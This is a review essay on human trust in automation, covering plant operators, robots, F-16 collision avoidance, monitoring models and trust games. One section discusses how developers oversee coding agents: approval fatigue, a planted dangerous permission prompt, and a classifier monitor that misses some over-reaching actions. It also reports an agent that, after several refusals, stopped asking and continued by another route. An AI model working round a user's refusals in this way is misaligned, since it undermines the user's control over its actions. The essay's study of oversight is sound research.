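The operator leaves the faulty controller in place for a second trial, and she keeps the plant under manual control for one trial after the controller recovers. Both times she acts on trust that lags behind her belief. A larger *s* would shorten both delays.

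The table also assumes that she finds out about the recovery while running the plant by hand. Gao and Lee acknowledge that their model takes information about the controller's and operator's capabilities as given. If she could learn about the controller only by using it, her belief would stay at 3. Her trust would be 4.20 after trial 4 and 3.84 after trial 5, and she would never switch back without some random fluctuation. Practice at manual control could also keep her from switching back, by raising her self-confidence.

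The model reproduces the inertia found in the experiments, but Gao and Lee concede that it needs testing against a wider range of data.

### Robots that fail and recover

An operator has less time to deliberate when driving a robot through a building than when running a juice plant. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people steer a real robot through a slalom course while its reliability dropped and recovered. Participants could let it drive autonomously or switch to a shared mode, in which it only assisted them. They also had a second task, and the workload was high enough that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time.

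When reliability dropped, participants changed how often and when they switched modes. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), who discuss the experiment in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, report that participants waited longer to return to autonomy after reliability improved than they had waited to leave it. One possible reason, based on the switching model, is that a driver in shared mode gets little evidence of how well the robot would now drive alone.

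Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, looked in the same data for signs that an operator had just lost trust. A voice warned participants immediately after each wrong turn and told them the penalty. Only 39 of the 400 mode switches in the three conditions with reliability drops followed a warning, so people mostly changed modes for some other reason.

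Among participants who switched after a warning, those who had accumulated more warnings reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of their time in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way of driving. This could fit the rule from the pasteurisation plant if their confidence in their own driving had fallen even further than their trust. Alternatively, because the robot became unreliable in autonomous mode, people who used that mode more may have heard more warnings and trusted the robot less as a result.

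It is unclear whether an early failure makes people quicker to take over. Kaniarasu and colleagues found that people reacted most slowly to warnings when reliability dropped near the start of a run. But they also cite an earlier analysis of the experiment, in which people switched out of autonomous mode twice as slowly when the drop came in the middle.

Feedback on how the robot is doing changes operators' behaviour more clearly than their trust. Yanco's slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, report a follow-up experiment in which feedback led people to switch more often and to divide control better between themselves and the robot. It also increased their workload, but their trust did not differ. A summary of the wider project on Grantome, a database of research grants, states that feedback can improve trust, but also that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its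 situation. If that is right, an operator may leave the robot in control partly because she cannot see what it is doing wrong.

In Chiou and colleagues' experiment, 20 people used a simulated robot to search a disaster site. They could drive it with a joypad, or click on a map and let it find its way. At one random point in each of five runs, noise disturbed the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds. At another, the participant had to compare pairs of rotated shapes, which made manual driving hard.

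Ten of the participants had sole control over the robot's mode. They spent 79.9% of their time in autonomy and rated their trust in the robot at 4.39 out of 5. Chiou and colleagues found no correlation between time in autonomy and trust. They could easily have missed a moderate one, because with so few people a correlation had to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and most participants were near the top of both scales.

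Participants who believed more strongly that their own actions determine what happens in their lives trusted the robot less (−0.67), but there was no sign that they used autonomy less. They may have handed over the driving because they needed to attend to the shapes, regardless of how much they trusted the robot.

### When the machine takes control

The other ten participants shared the power to switch modes with the robot, which is called mixed-initiative control. Software compared the robot's speed with the speed an expert planner would expect, and changed the mode when the gap became too large. It could take over from a struggling driver, or hand the driving back to her when the robot was struggling. The alarm that signals an autopilot disconnecting alerted her to the switch.

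This group spent 76.8% of the time in autonomy, but the software made some of the switches, so the figure no longer reflects only the participants' choices. The switches participants made themselves are more informative. Those who felt that they and the robot understood each other made fewer of them (−0.66) and finished faster (−0.72). The group's trust rose from 4.6 in the first run to 4.9 in the last. Participants may have found it easier to let the software take control because they could take it back, but the experiment had no comparison group without that option.

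The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash and the pilot has not reacted by the last moment at which recovery is possible, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control. The intervention takes seconds. In 2016, the system recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn.

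It is hard to say when such a pilot relinquishes control. By leaving the system switched on, she gives it standing permission to start a recovery without her input, so she does not delegate the recovery when it happens. Letting the manoeuvre finish is non-intervention if she is awake, because she can override it. If she is unconscious, she cannot, so her failure to override it is not behaviour.

Pilots had an obvious reason to dislike automatic collision avoidance, because a system that wrongly took the controls during a low attack run or in close formation could kill them. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Waiting until the last moment helps the system avoid impeding the pilot, because an alert pilot will normally have pulled up by then.

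In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that the test pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on a recovery that resembled what they would have flown themselves, and on training in which they could see the system work. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots and found that most had received the system well. Reports of lives saved strengthened the pilots' trust, though they remained somewhat sceptical.

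These were interviews, so they are better evidence of pilots' attitudes than of how often pilots switched the system off or fought it. Ho and colleagues also found that a display cue showing that the system is close to activating might change how pilots fly. A pilot who used the cue to judge how low she could safely go would be relying on the system well before it took control.

### Why reversible hand-overs ask for less trust

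Smithson argues that uncertainty damages trust less when a decision can be steered or reversed. He draws on work with Yakov Ben-Haim, in which they argue that such decisions hold up better under extreme uncertainty than irrevocable ones. A supervisor who can correct a robot as it works does not need to foresee everything that might go wrong. She can start with a poor estimate and improve it, and the unknowns frighten her less.

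Suppose that, compared with doing a task by hand, a supervisor who hands it to a robot gains *g* if the robot succeeds and loses *E* on average if it fails. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, handing over the task is better on average when *p* exceeds *E*/(*g* + *E*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gain is 1 and the loss from an unchecked failure is 99. If she cannot intervene, the robot's chance of success, *p*, must exceed 99%. If she can always catch a failure, at a loss of 3, *p* need only exceed 75%. If she catches nine failures in ten, the average loss per failure is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 99 = 12.6 and *p* must exceed about 93%, so missing one failure in ten removes most of the benefit of the override.

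There is less experimental support for the psychological claim. Smithson relies on an experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues (2015) in which a home robot made unusual requests. People's willingness to comply depended on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone. But undoing an effect is different from taking back control. The supervisor may be able to take the joystick at any time and still be unable to put leaked acid back into the tank. The participants were also following requests, so the result is more direct evidence about compliance than about handing over a task.

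An override that cannot be used in time can make a person feel safer than she is. The supervisor six steps from the stop button may feel that she can always intervene, and so hand over control to a robot that succeeds 80% of the time. That would be reasonable if she could catch every failure. But the pipe cracks before she reaches the button, so the robot would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to justify the same decision. Handing over control reversibly requires less trust only if the person can take it back before a failure does damage.

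How prepared an operator is to take over matters as much as whether she can reach the controls. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that process plants may automate normal operation and leave abnormal conditions to people. The operator then has to take over when the process is least predictable, and she may need several minutes just to work out what state the plant is in.

The F-16 is an exception in the other direction. An unconscious pilot cannot take back control, but leaving the automatic recovery system on requires little trust in its ability to save her, because without it she would almost certainly die. Even a system that recovered the aircraft half the time would be worth having. She does have to trust it not to interfere the rest of the time, when she can fly the aircraft herself.

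## Watching and instructing less

The F-16's automatic recovery system does not need watching, because it is designed to act when the pilot fails to. With most other machines, an override helps only if someone notices a problem. A supervisor who has handed an inspection to a robot therefore has to decide how closely to follow its work. She can watch the camera feed throughout, check it every ten minutes, or wait for the report. She can also micro-manage the robot, which means instructing, approving or checking it step by step.

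Watching and micromanaging don't always go together. A supervisor might watch the whole feed without giving any instructions, or approve every step without looking at what the robot is doing.

### Discretion over means

Smithson's requirement that a trustee have some freedom from surveillance and micro-management can be laid out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trusting someone means leaving them some discretion over how they reach the goal.
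2. Constant surveillance, or a demand that they account for every step, takes that discretion away.
3. Trust therefore requires some non-surveillance and at least temporary freedom from micro-management.

Smithson's trustor gives up the entitlement to watch constantly, but she may still look now and then. A supervisor who checks the feed twice an hour easily meets this condition.

The first premise rests on the exchange mentioned earlier, in which the trustor accepts uncertainty about the means in return for less uncertainty about the goal. When the supervisor sends the robot to inspect a weld, she becomes more confident of getting a good answer, but she doesn't know which route it will take, how often it will repeat a doubtful reading, or what it will do if the steel is wet. Smithson thinks people find uncertainty about the means easier to bear than uncertainty about the goal, though the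 trustor still has to judge that the exchange is worth its risks.

Smithson contrasts trust with contracts. If the supervisor hires an inspection firm under a contract that fixes the method, requires a log of every reading and penalises missed readings, she keeps much of the knowledge and control that a trustor gives up. Smithson notes that such a contract could even be based on distrust. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because no contract covers everything. The firm's technician still decides how hard to press the gauge against the steel, and the supervisor has to trust him to do that well.

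The exchange describes people who could not reach the goal as reliably on their own, so it doesn't fit every hand-over. Suppose the supervisor would judge 95 welds in 100 correctly if she climbed the tank herself, and the robot judges 90 correctly. She sends the robot anyway, because the climb would take her all day. She saves a day but is less certain about both the method and the result. She still seems to be trusting the robot.

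The second premise applies better to people than to machines. An employee whose manager stands behind him may stop using his own judgement and do whatever he thinks the manager wants to see. An inspection robot takes the same route whether or not anyone is watching, so surveillance alone does not reduce its discretion, although having to wait for approval of every metre would.

A defender of the argument could focus on the supervisor instead of the robot. A supervisor who sees everything the robot does and can stop it at any moment has accepted very little uncertainty about the means, so she has not really made the exchange. But this version counts against watching only when she watches so that she can step in.

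### Watching without distrust

People also watch machines for reasons other than guarding against failure. An engineer may follow a robot's feed because she enjoys it, or because she is writing the manual. One way to tell whether she is watching as a precaution is to ask what she would do if the feed went dead. If she would let the robot carry on unwatched, she was not watching as a precaution. Watching for pleasure is therefore compatible with trust even on Keren's account, which rules out only precautions against failure.

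Monitoring out of duty is a harder case. Suppose regulations require an airline pilot to monitor the autopilot. She watches the instruments in order to catch a failure, yet she may be fully confident that there won't be one. Smithson could reply that she has the attitude of trust but that the rules keep her from expressing it by watching less. His argument would then still hold as a claim about trusting relationships, but he would have to admit that we can infer little about her state of mind from her monitoring.

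He could add that she still doesn't micromanage the autopilot. She sets a course and an altitude but doesn't approve each small movement of the control surfaces. To judge whether she trusts the autopilot, an observer should therefore look at what she does where the rules give her a choice. Mayer and colleagues suggest reverse-scoring monitoring, but this makes sense only where monitoring is optional.

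It is just as easy to misread someone who rarely looks. Whether she is careless depends on how often she ought to look, and a simple model gives an answer. Suppose each look costs her *c*, faults begin at random at a rate of *f* per hour, and a fault costs *d* for every hour that it goes unnoticed. If she looks every *T* hours, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. Her average cost per hour is then

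*c*/*T* + *fdT*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*fd*)).

Suppose an operator loses 1 unit each time she looks at a machine and 100 units for each hour a fault goes unnoticed. If a fault occurs every 50 hours, she should look once an hour. If the manufacturer improves the machine so that a fault occurs only every 200 hours, she should look every two hours. She will then sometimes find a fault that began more than an hour earlier, but that alone doesn't make her complacent. To call her complacent, a researcher has to show that she looked less often than the machine's record and the stakes warranted.

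### How long a person can leave a robot

The cost of looking rises when one person runs several machines, because attention to one robot is attention taken from the others. Roboticists call the length of time a person can leave a robot alone, before its performance falls too far, its *neglect tolerance*. In a given task, the *neglect time* is how long the robot stays above an acceptable level by itself, and the *interaction time* is how long the person needs to get it back there. The number of robots one person can run is the *fan-out*:

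fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an inspection robot works well alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, it takes up 1 minute in every 10 of the supervisor's time, so she can run (9 + 1)/1 = 10 robots. If she steps in after every 2 minutes instead, she can run only (2 + 1)/1 = 3, even though the robots are no worse.

Overtrust also causes problems. If the supervisor takes on 16 robots, each gets one minute of help every 16 minutes. It works alone for the other 15 minutes and performs below the acceptable level for the last 6.

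The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that two robots never need help at once and that switching between them takes no time. If the supervisor needs an extra minute to work out what each robot has been doing, the interaction time doubles to 2 minutes and the fan-out drops to (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5, or five whole robots.

The number of robots a person runs is a poor measure of her trust, since her employer may have assigned them. A better measure is how long she leaves each robot alone compared with how long she safely could. But this also depends on how busy she is. A supervisor whose three robots need only 3 minutes of her attention in every 10 may step in every 2 minutes because she has nothing else to do.

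### Where people look

Researchers can measure attention directly by tracking people's eye movements. If trust makes people feel less need to check a machine, those who trust it more should look at it less.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people monitored a system with the help of an automated aid. Participants who had more trust in the aid's performance looked at the monitoring task less often. Trust based on how the aid works or why its builders made it was not related to how often they looked.

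The difference makes sense if people choose how often to look roughly as they should under the model above. The best interval between looks depends on how often the machine fails, which is what beliefs about performance concern. Knowing why somebody built the machine doesn't help much with that decision. But three experiments could easily miss a weak relationship, and the causation behind the observed correlation may run the other way. Someone who seldom looks at a machine sees fewer of its mistakes, and may trust it more as a result.

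In a later preprint, *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 participants do a tracking task while monitoring a system with a signalling aid that was right 70% of the time. Over three sessions, participants' trust in the aid's performance rose and they looked at the monitoring task less. It made no difference whether the researchers had presented the aid as automation or as autonomy.

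Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated experience helps people match their trust to what a system can do. That may be right, but the two trends don't establish it. Participants could have looked less because of practice or boredom rather than trust, and an aid that is wrong three times in ten needs a fair amount of checking. Without knowing how often participants should have looked, we can't distinguish good calibration from complacency.

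Findings from driving are less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier literature as mixed but note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automated system was on.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

A company that runs a software agent can see how thousands of people oversee it in their ordinary work. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In early 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default. Developers could turn on full auto-approval, which let the agent act without asking, and they could interrupt it at any time.

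Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

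Interruptions did not become rarer, so auto-approval does not seem to mean simply paying less attention. Anthropic suggests that people instead change how they oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. In the terms used here, experienced users give up micro-management but keep some surveillance.

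This shift probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of work would have to raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns by itself. That would require people to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval on and only 1% with it off (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9). Such a large gap is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also take on harder tasks that need more correction, a possibility Anthropic itself raises.

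The increase in auto-approval is also hard to interpret. Some of it may come from people changing a default they never liked. Developers who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. The company had its own AI model sort half a million interruptions by cause. In the largest group (32%), users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to go on alone.

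The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A machine that asks for help at the right moments needs less watching, because its operator doesn't have to find every problem herself. Anthropic concedes that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### The planted command

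A person can approve an agent's request without reading it, but has to notice something to interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to describe people who face many permission prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

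A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a developer who reads every prompt will still approve nearly all of them if nearly all are harmless. In the August data, however, users rejected the agent's plans for whole tasks 39% of the time, so they were clearly willing to turn it down. They may have read plans more carefully than single requests, but plans may also have given them more to object to. We can't tell which from the percentages alone.

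For an experiment described in the same announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

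Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more prompts. That is close to the 3% of all permission requests that Claude Code's users reject in ordinary work.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but differences between testers could account for some of it unless the researchers randomly assigned the planted prompt's position. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may have been overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late in the sequence.

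The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose. A developer with customers' data on her machine might read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made the testers more careful than usual.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a reason to welcome a poor result for human review, because the same announcement made "auto mode" the default on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier (a second AI program) checks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic had earlier been more cautious. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent tried to exceed what its user had authorised, and it advised against using the classifier in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

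The company also has data on sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Auto mode still keeps some checks. A developer who turns it on stops micro-managing the agent, but a second machine takes over part of the checking, so she now relies on both.

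### What developers say they do

Researchers outside the company have also found that people often approve actions with little attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default; respondents could choose several answers. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving each request "kind of defeats the point of being faster", because he had to click something every ten seconds.

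The fan-out formula shows how strong that pressure is. Suppose an agent works for 10 seconds between requests and a developer needs 5 seconds to read each one. She can keep (10 + 5)/5 = 3 agents busy. If she approves requests without reading them, which takes 1 second each, she can keep (10 + 1)/1 = 11 busy. Not reading therefore helps a developer with a deadline a great deal, and does harm only in the rare case that a request is dangerous.

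Many developers say they save their attention for risky requests. In the survey, 76.6% reported looking more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. This would be sensible, since mistakes on such requests would do the most harm. But it is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the 1,053 testers, most of whom approved a plainly dangerous command. The testers had less at stake, but people may also overestimate how reliably they notice a dangerous request, especially after dozens of harmless ones.

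Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not significant. Even for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, 21% of developers often gave approval without close review.

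Smithson's exchange helps to explain this. The careful reviewers inspect the code to be sure of the result, and in return they accept some uncertainty about how the agent produced it. This exchange is reasonable when the process itself does no harm. The inspection robot's route across the tank, for example, hardly matters if the reading is right. But a coding agent can delete data or expose a password while producing flawless code, and someone who reviews only the code won't see that.

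Developers who knew about the risks tended to be less careful. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps those who approve carelessly run into more incidents and learn about the risks that way, but we can't determine this from a survey taken at one point in time.

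Approving individual actions is only one way to oversee an agent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52.3% said they check the result afterwards, and 50.5% said they set limits in advance, for instance by blocking access to certain folders. Some respondents (40.2%) said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring. These methods can be combined, so a developer who has set limits in advance can watch the agent less without taking on more risk.

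Refusing single actions may not even give a developer control over how an agent does its work. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route was consistent with his refusals. Rejecting a plan avoids some of this problem, because it rules out a whole approach before the work begins.

### Approval without attention

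Suppose two developers each have an agent run 50 commands. The first turns on auto-approval after confining her agent to one folder and making a backup. She glances at its progress occasionally and reads the changes at the end. The second leaves the permission prompts on and clicks "yes" 50 times without reading them.

Only the first developer has given up micro-management. The second still clicks to approve her agent's actions, but her agent has just as much discretion as the first developer's, except that it has to wait for the clicks. A researcher who counted approvals in the logs as monitoring would conclude that the second developer trusts her agent less. She may risk a greater loss, since she has no backup and no limits on what the agent can reach, and believes that the prompts protect her.

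Her clicks are also weak evidence of trust. She may approve commands because she thinks the agent is reliable, or because she is tired or in a hurry. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A permission system that learned from her behaviour would start allowing commands she has never considered. The first developer decided which steps to leave to the agent and what to check herself, so her choices are better evidence of what she is willing to entrust to it.

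The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are paying attention to what they approve. Researchers can test this by planting a request that no attentive person would accept. Timing the answers can also reveal inattention, since a developer who approves a long command within half a second has not read it. A slow answer doesn't prove attention, because a developer who takes a minute may have been doing something else.

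## Accepting the risk that the machine fails

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from trusting action. A developer takes a risk when she lets her coding agent work on files she has not backed up, but not merely by being sure that it will never delete the wrong ones.

The machine-safety standard ISO 12100 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. If an inspection robot has misread 5 of its last 1,000 welds, its supervisor can estimate the probability of an error from that record. When she first uses the robot on an unfamiliar steel, she has no such record, and her situation is better called uncertainty. She can still guess the probability, but an equally careful colleague may guess a very different number.

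People act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Suppose the developer thinks her files are backed up, but the backup failed last week. She could lose months of work, yet she perceives almost no danger. On Mayer and colleagues' account, she is not trusting the agent with her files, because trust requires recognising the risk. They cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who used the word "confidence" instead of "trust" for cases where people never consider an alternative, such as carrying a weapon when they leave home each morning. By that standard, Nguyen's pedestrian, who never thinks about the pavement, has confidence in it but does not trust it.

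The same person may take risks in one situation and avoid them in another. Weber, in *Personality and risk taking*, attributes such differences mainly to how risky each situation looks to the person, and much less to changes in their willingness to bear risk. For example, a developer who stops making backups has probably come to see less danger in going without them.

### The trust fall

In a trust fall, one person leans back until she can no longer stop herself, and her partner either catches her or lets her fall. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, use the game to explain a model of trust that a robot could compute. They define trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act in a way that "mitigates the trustor's risk" when she has put something at stake. To describe the situation they use an outcome matrix, a table from game theory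 that lists what people get for each combination of choices. With invented payoffs for the person who may lean back, it looks like this:

| | Partner catches | Partner does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| She leans back | 12 | 0 |
| She stays standing | 6 | 6 |

The situation calls for trust because it meets these conditions:

- She has to choose before she knows what her partner will do.
- If she leans back, what she gets depends on her partner, and the difference is big enough to matter.
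- If she stays standing, she gets about the same whatever her partner does.
- She prefers a catch to standing, and standing to a fall.

She must also believe that a catch is probable enough. Wagner and colleagues do not say how probable, but the threshold follows from the rule given earlier for handing over a task. A catch leaves her 6 better off than standing and a fall leaves her 6 worse off, so leaning back is better on average when the chance of a catch exceeds 6/(6 + 6), or 50%. If the payoff for a fall is −18 instead of 0, a fall leaves her 24 worse off than standing, and the threshold rises to 24/(6 + 24), or 80%.

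Wagner and colleagues calculate the risk of leaning back by multiplying the loss by its probability, and compare the result with the person's aversion to risk. They measure the loss relative to the payoff of being caught, which is 12. If her partner drops her 30% of the time, the risk is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 when the payoff of a fall is 0, and 0.3 × 30 = 9 when it is −18. Someone who decides purely by average payoff tolerates a risk of up to 6, because a catch gains her 6 over standing. She would therefore accept the risk of 3.6 and refuse the risk of 9. A more risk-averse person might refuse both.

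To test whether ordinary people distinguish trust in the same way, the team had 128 online participants read short stories in which Alice and Bob faced decisions about an investment, a route or a job applicant. When a story met the conditions for trust, 93% of answers agreed that it required trust, but only 66% agreed that trust was not required when a story failed them. Wagner and colleagues apply the 66% in one place to all the stories that failed the conditions, and in another only to those in which the trustor's own choice made no difference. A lift passenger between floors also has no choice that makes a difference, and many people seem willing to call that kind of dependence trust.

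### Trusting too much and too little

The threshold helps separate mistaken beliefs from mistaken actions. Suppose the partner catches people 70% of the time. Someone who believes the figure is 90% overtrusts him, and someone who believes it is 40% undertrusts him. If the threshold is 50%, both should lean back, but the undertrusting person stays standing. If the threshold is 80%, both should stay standing, but the overtrusting person leans back. In each case, the other person makes the right choice despite a mistaken belief.

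Overtrust therefore leads to a wrong choice only when the threshold lies between the machine's actual reliability and the reliability people think it has. A driver can overrate her lane-keeping system for years without making a bad decision, then make one on her first mountain road, where a failure would do far more harm and so the threshold is higher.

The 1997 survey *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, calls overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". Misuse can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Overtrust can cause misuse and undertrust can cause disuse, but people also make these mistakes for other reasons. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) describes operators who do not realise that they can choose between the machine and manual control, and others who misjudge the value of either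 option. An operator may know exactly how often a machine fails and still misuse it because she thinks a failure would do little harm.

Disuse often follows false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to alarms whose sensitivity was set without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a plant leaks on one day in 1,000, and its alarm goes off on 99% of days with a leak and 2% of days without one. In 100,000 days, the alarm will go off on 99 days with a leak and 1,998 days without one, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are real.

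An operator who ignores this alarm may correctly believe that it is probably false, but whether she is wrong to ignore it depends on the stakes. If a check costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 when there is a leak, she should check every time, because each check prevents an average loss of 4.7 units. If it prevents a loss of only 10, she should ignore the alarm, because each check prevents an average loss of about 0.5, which is less than the check costs.

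Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how people will perform afterwards. Operators cannot correct this by adjusting their trust, because they did not make the decision to automate.

### What the payoffs leave out

Many people give a small chance of disaster more weight than it warrants. Suppose a woman knows that her partner catches people 85% of the time, but when deciding, she treats the 15% chance of a fall as if it were 25%. With a threshold of 80%, leaning back is better on average, yet she stays standing. An observer might conclude that she trusts her partner too little, although she judges his reliability correctly.

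Wagner and colleagues' model can account for her choice, since it includes individual risk aversion and does not assume that people act rationally. But if researchers infer that aversion from the choice itself, they can use it to explain any choice. They need to measure it beforehand, which Wagner and colleagues concede they did not do. A single measure may also not be enough. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, developed a questionnaire that measures attitudes to financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks separately.

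The value of the safe option may also depend on what the machine would have done. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, imagine a driver choosing between autonomous mode and driving herself. Autonomous mode is worth 50 to her if it works and −100 if it fails. If she drives herself and has an accident although autonomous mode would have worked, she gets −50 because she will regret her choice. If she drives herself and then learns that autonomous mode was faulty, she gets 30 for the satisfaction of having been right.

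With these numbers, autonomous mode is the better choice when its chance of working exceeds 57%. If driving herself were worth 0 in both cases, the threshold would be 67%. Her feelings about being right or wrong therefore make her more willing to use the car but don't increase her trust in it.

A more basic objection is that a gambler can take the same odds without trusting anyone. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time and pays 12 for heads and 0 for tails offers the same bet as the partner, but someone who bets on the coin does not trust it, just as Mayer and colleagues' farmer does not trust the rain. Wagner and colleagues could answer that a coin doesn't act and so cannot be a trustee. This reply works well for human partners but less well for an inspection robot, because a supervisor who knows only the robot's error rate may treat it exactly like a weighted coin. A situation that meets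 the conditions calls for trust, but a person who takes the risk may not do so out of trust.

People can also take risks beside a robot without relying on it to work. Ren and Belpaeme (2024), in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, had 38 people inflate balloons on a screen. Each pump could earn them more, but they lost the balloon's earnings if it burst. A small humanoid robot urged them to keep pumping, and touching it, for instance by shaking its hand, increased their risk-taking. In a second experiment, touching a plastic box had no such effect. The robot influenced people, but whether a balloon burst did not depend on how well the robot worked.

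### Lending money to a robot

In the standard trust game, a sender has 10 dollars and decides how much to send to a receiver. The experimenter triples that sum, and the receiver returns as much as he likes. If the sender sends everything and the receiver returns half of the 30 dollars, each ends up with 15. If he returns nothing, she loses all 10. She gains only if he returns more than a third of what he received, so the amount she sends directly measures the risk she takes.

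Razin and Feigh explain that game theorists also require temptation, meaning that the receiver would gain by keeping the money. If he cared only about money, he would keep it all, and a sender who expected this would send nothing. In experiments, people trust and repay trust more often than payoffs and aversion to risk would predict. Proposed explanations include guilt, kindness, dislike of inequality and concern for reputation.

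A robot in a trust game returns the amount its program sets, without any temptation to keep the money. A sender who gives it 8 dollars may be betting on its programmers' generosity, or on her own idea of how such a program would work. She cannot be betting on its skill, because the standard game doesn't require any. Razin and Feigh point out that such games leave out capability and familiarity, both of which researchers stress when they study trust in robots.

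*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) reports on a version of the game that does involve skill. Each of 44 participants received 50 dollars and acted as a banker for five rounds, lending a "runner" between 1 and 13 dollars each time. The runner was either a small humanoid robot or a person in another room. The runner steered through a virtual maze collecting boxes that earned money, then sent some of the money back, though participants were actually watching recordings.

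In rounds 3 and 4 the runner let the banker down. Depending on the group, it ran into buildings, collected mostly boxes that benefited only the runner, or returned less than it had promised for no visible reason. The banker got back the same amount in all three groups.

Loans shrank from round to round, but less so when the runner was a robot (*F* = 4.7, partial η² = 0.12, a moderate effect). Bankers lent similar amounts to robots and people until the runner first let them down, and lent more to robots afterwards. Alarcon and colleagues had predicted the reverse for blunders and broken promises, reasoning that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and forgive their errors less easily.

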